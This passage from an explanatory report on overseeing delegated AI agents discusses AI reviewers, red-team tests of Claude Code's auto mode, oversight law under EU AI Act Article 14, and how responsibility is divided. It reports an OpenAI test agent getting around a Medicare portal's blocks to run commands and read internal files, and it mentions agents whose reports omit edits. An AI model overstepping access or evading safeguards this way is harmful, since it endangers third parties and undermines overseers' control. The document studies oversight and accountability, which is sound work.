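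Choosing a reviewer from another company may therefore help a little, but giving the reviewer different evidence should help more. An AI reviewer that reads the agent's summary can repeat a mistake in it. One that compares the old and new totals on last month's invoices could notice a changed refund the agent never mentioned. If an ordinary test or a proof checker can settle the question, its result is better evidence than a second model's opinion. In one chemistry project that Ding and colleagues describe, GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

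### Over-reliance on the reviewer

Another objection is that the owner may now trust the reviewer too much. If auto mode raises no alarm, the owner may conclude that the refund code is fine, even though auto mode never examined it. At the company in He and colleagues' study, human review became rarer as automated review spread. One would expect this if people leave the checking to the AI, though the study does not show that one caused the other.

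People can also easily misunderstand what a reviewer has checked. Claude Code has a separate evaluator that decides whether the agent has reached the user's goal. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the evaluator judges only what appears in the conversation and does not run commands or read files. It can confirm that all the tests passed if the conversation includes the test results. If the goal is just "Finish the project", the evaluator may accept the agent's claim to have finished.

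Letting the reviewer read the agent's reasoning is also only a partial solution, because developers report that stated reasoning is becoming less reliable for monitoring.

The best reply to this objection is that the reviewer has a narrower task than the agent. Nobody can list every way to repair an invoice program, but a tester can plant 1,000 dangerous commands and count how many the reviewer blocks. The tester can also repeat the test after every update, which would be hard with human reviewers.

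Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against some of them, Apollo tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

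Such tests measure only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, and the range from 5.7% to 81% shows how much that choice matters. A test can also be too easy to be informative. Anthropic paid the company Trajectory Labs to try to hijack its agents with hidden instructions, and none of the 720 attempts against each of three models succeeded in auto mode. But with the permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop.

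A tester should also run each case more than once. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their test with identical inputs, auto mode changed its verdict on about 4% to 5% of the actions.

### What is left for people

An AI reviewer needs a policy to apply. In auto mode, people can specify which systems belong to them, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. Anthropic says that, by default, the classifier treats only the code repository in use as trusted. The owner of the invoice program could add a rule against sending anything to customers. An organisation can also forbid some actions even when one of its users asks for them.

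Someone also has to test the reviewer on the organisation's own work. The owner could plant a wrong rounding rule, an unreported change to refunds and a command that would email customers, along with harmless changes that look similar. The harmless changes are needed to measure how often the reviewer stops good work. The test would also show which faults the reviewer never checks for.

People then decide the cases that the reviewer passes to them. This works only if the reviewer is unsure about the cases it is likely to get wrong. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people decided about 15% of the sentences, but the AI made roughly 125 of its 236 errors on the other 85%, where it was more confident. People checking only the uncertain cases would have missed those errors.

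The owner should therefore also check a random sample of the work that the reviewer accepts. In that experiment, a 5% sample of the AI's confident verdicts would have covered 82 sentences and, on average, about six errors. That would have been enough to show that confident verdicts were sometimes wrong, but not to find most of the mistakes. A sample is not enough where a single mistake could do serious damage, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the invoice program, that would include any change to the tax rule, even if the reviewer had not flagged it.

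## Who is responsible for overseeing a delegated agent?

Telling people to review high-stakes changes achieves little unless a specific person has the time, skill and authority to do it. An organisation can also appoint a reviewer who has none of these and is mainly there to take the blame when a fault gets through.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can end up taking the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

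One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light had gone out, which meant only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators thought the valve had closed. Their instruments led them to believe that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. A presidential commission called the operators' actions the major factor, although it also criticised their training and the design of the control room.

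Agents' logs can mislead people in much the same way. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a log misled the user about the pizza order. If the user had been ordering for an employer, the record would have shown an employee approving the wrong order.

The nearest person may still be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing little about their complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Elish's idea is most useful here as a reason to ask who arranged the work, since Uber had given one person the tedious job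 of watching a car that usually drove itself.

Passi and Singh apply the term to people who use AI agents and remain formally accountable when they can no longer follow how the agents make decisions. How well it fits depends on who chose to delegate. The owner of the invoice program chose to use an agent and could have declined. An employee whose manager has doubled the output target and supplied an agent to meet it has much less choice, but the log will still record that employee's approvals.

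### Does requiring an overseer make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies technology policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibited decisions made by software alone, while others required the person to have discretion or a meaningful part in the decision. Green wrote that the evidence suggested people can't perform the oversight these policies require, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Green also argued that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, and for agencies and vendors to avoid blame, because they provide false assurance that someone will catch those mistakes.

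Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would review the justification before the agency could go ahead.

A defender of oversight rules can reply that a named overseer is still better than none. Even an inattentive reviewer catches some faults. People harmed by a decision also have someone to complain to, and other staff know who can stop the system.

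Whether that reply succeeds depends partly on how much more an organisation uses a system because someone is overseeing it. In Anthropic's planted-command study, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a firm's overseers caught the same share of faults, 86.4% would get through. If the firm felt reassured and gave its agents 16% more work of the same kind, about as many faults would get through as without oversight, because 1.16 × 0.864 is about 1. If the overseers caught 60% of faults, the firm would have to give its agents two and a half times as much work to cancel the benefit.

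Green wrote about government algorithms before AI agents were common, and he doesn't estimate how much oversight policies increase the algorithms' use. Still, his demand for evidence is a good answer to both sides. A firm that has measured how often its reviewers catch errors can tell whether they protect anyone, and it can appoint a named overseer without pretending that this makes a poor system safe.

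### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

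- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

This list largely overlaps with Passi and Singh's four conditions: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. The provision on automation bias is unusual in a law because it allows for the possibility that the overseer may fail too. But awareness of the bias may not help much. The pilots in Mosier's simulator study shut down an engine on a false warning alone, then said they wouldn't do that. Mitchell and colleagues also object that such frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements at each decision.

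The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Articles 12, 13, 26 and 73 contain many of the details.

| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Builds in controls for the overseer where technically feasible, and identifies further measures for the deployer | Carries out those measures |
| Explains the system's limits and how to oversee it | Follows the instructions and monitors the system |
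| Makes the system record events automatically | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Reports serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days | Tells the provider and the authorities about serious incidents |
| | Appoints overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

An individual employee is neither a provider nor a deployer under the Act. The employer must choose a competent person to oversee the system and support them, so a firm that appoints an untrained employee with no power to stop the system has itself broken the rule.

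None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

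### How well the rule fits a general-purpose agent

A system's risk class under the Act depends mainly on its intended purpose, but a general-purpose agent has no single purpose. Repairing an invoice program is not on the high-risk list, but ranking job applicants is. A firm that switches an agent from the first task to the second can become its provider under Article 25, because it has changed the system's purpose. The firm would then be responsible for designing controls into a product it may be unable to alter.

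Article 14 also seems to suit systems that produce an output for someone to consider, such as a credit score, which a bank employee can disregard before it affects anyone. An agent may already have sent emails or changed files by the time someone reads its output. Stopping an agent in a "safe state" can also be hard, because interrupting it halfway through the refund code could leave the program unable to process refunds.

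Under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents, but they don't have to ensure that someone oversees each task. For most everyday work with agents, then, Article 14 is more useful as a checklist for a careful firm than as a legal protection.

### User, deploying organisation or developer

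Responsibility could fall mainly on the user who gives the agent a task, the organisation that deploys it or the developer that built it. Each has some of what an overseer needs.

| | Knowledge | Control | Means to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Knows what the task was for, but seldom how the agent tends to fail | Can word the request, refuse an action or stop the run | Usually small |
| Deploying organisation | Knows its own rules and who could suffer from a mistake | Sets permissions, workloads and review time, and can decide against using an agent | Larger, and it may have insurance |
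| Developer | Knows its test results and can see failures across many customers, but not a customer's tax rule | Can change the model, its default settings and its logs | Often the largest, though not for a start-up or a volunteer project |

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 1,000 firms use an agent whose reports omit some of its edits, and this costs each firm $200 a year. The developer could correct the reports for $50,000, while each firm could avoid the loss with $150 of extra checking. If the firms bear the loss, they will spend a total of $150,000 on checking. If the developer has to compensate them, it will spend $50,000 on the correction. The firms could in theory share the cost of the correction, but 1,000 small customers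 rarely organise themselves.

By the same reasoning, the owner is responsible for the rounding rule, because the developer would otherwise have to learn the tax rules of every country where it has customers. If developers paid for every mistake, owners would also have less reason to check the rule.

It therefore makes sense to divide responsibility by the kind of fault. The developer should answer for misleading reports and controls that don't work, and the deploying organisation for the permissions it grants and the review it pays for. The user should answer for their requests and for ignoring warnings they could understand. In a small firm, the owner may be both user and deployer.

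A customer who receives a wrong invoice can't tell whether the firm that sent it or the agent's developer caused the error, and shouldn't have to find out. The firm should correct the invoice, then recover the cost from the developer if a fault in the agent caused the error. That will be difficult if the firm's contract caps what the developer has to pay, or if the firm can't obtain the logs.

### What a deploying organisation should arrange

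Passi and Singh recommend that, before adopting an agent, organisations name the people who can halt it, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or challenge a result before anyone relies on it. A reviewer who first has to get a busy manager's permission is unlikely to stop an agent that will send an email in ten seconds.

They also want organisations to make oversight part of someone's job, with time and training for it, rather than an informal addition to a full workload. In the earlier invented example, checking a result took 10 minutes. A firm whose agent completes 30 such tasks a week would need five hours of staff time a week to check them. If it allowed one hour, the average check would last two minutes, and the firm would share the blame for what the reviewer missed. The reviewer must also know the subject, and may need regular practice to stay skilled in it.

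Passi and Singh would make access to logs a condition of adoption, so that it does not depend on the developer's goodwill after something has gone wrong. They would also make adoption conditional on a right to independent assessment and rules on how long the developer keeps its data. Organisations should also decide in advance what counts as an incident and who has to report it. Passi and Singh's definition includes unauthorised tool use and failures of method as well as security breaches, so the laboratory would have reported the fruit-fly shortcut even though it gave the right number.

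Passi and Singh base these recommendations on fieldwork and interviews and do not compare organisations that follow them with those that don't. Their advice on contracts also protects only organisations with a contract, but an agent can harm people who have never dealt with its developer.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

That happened in Australia in June 2026. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of its public products. For the test, it had an agent research public medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme.

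Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the portal had blocked the agent, which "found a way around those blocks". OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had made the portal's server carry out its instructions without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

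In this case OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once, so it shared responsibility for oversight with nobody else. It was also best placed to notice the breach. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has since said the company monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. Evidently no such alarm alerted anyone in June. OpenAI found the breach only when it searched billions of old test and training runs, in a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

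Services Australia could also have noticed the breach, since its portal had refused the agent's requests. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed it. The portal was old, and the minister in charge asked staff to move its data to a better-protected site.

Documents tabled in parliament on 23 November give the fullest account of what happened next. These dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Some other reports date the breach to 18 June, probably because of the time difference with the United States.

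| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
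| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese makes it public | 97 |

The portal stayed online for at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach, and OpenAI knew of the breach for at least 29 days before telling Services Australia. Anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government took another nine days to pass the news from a shared inbox to the prime minister's office, partly because staff had rated the impact as low.

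### The October hearing and what followed

Kwon apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and called OpenAI's response "not good enough". He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter, so they had contacted technical staff at the agency. They had also wanted to know more before telling anyone, but the company had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". It had recently told New South Wales about a separate breach within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* adds that the company was checking its tests back to November 2025 for other cases.

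Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. He suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. That is sensible advice, but weak security doesn't make the agency responsible for what OpenAI's agent did.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. They acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The case for a duty is strong because the developer may be the only one that knows about a breach. The EU's duty to report serious incidents might not cover a breach like this one, which ministers called minor, so a useful rule would have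 to include near misses.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. Albanese told reporters that they included mandatory reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes more cautious wording, in which the government is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The reviewers also suggested exploring legal protections for developers that report incidents and near misses. Without such protections, a company that expects to be punished for what it finds has a reason not to search its old logs.

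They also proposed considering a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company didn't take reasonable steps to prevent. This would put responsibility on the developer, which can monitor its own tests. The government plans to create a regulator that can impose large penalties, and expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. The computer scientist Toby Walsh thinks AI companies are so rich that fines won't be enough, and wants the people in charge of them to be criminally liable.

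OpenAI faces no prosecution over the Medicare breach. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the review had found the government's cybersecurity protections to be "really good". But the government has not published the full report, so the public can't check why nobody at Services Australia noticed the agent. Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether the June breach would have been illegal under the proposed laws.
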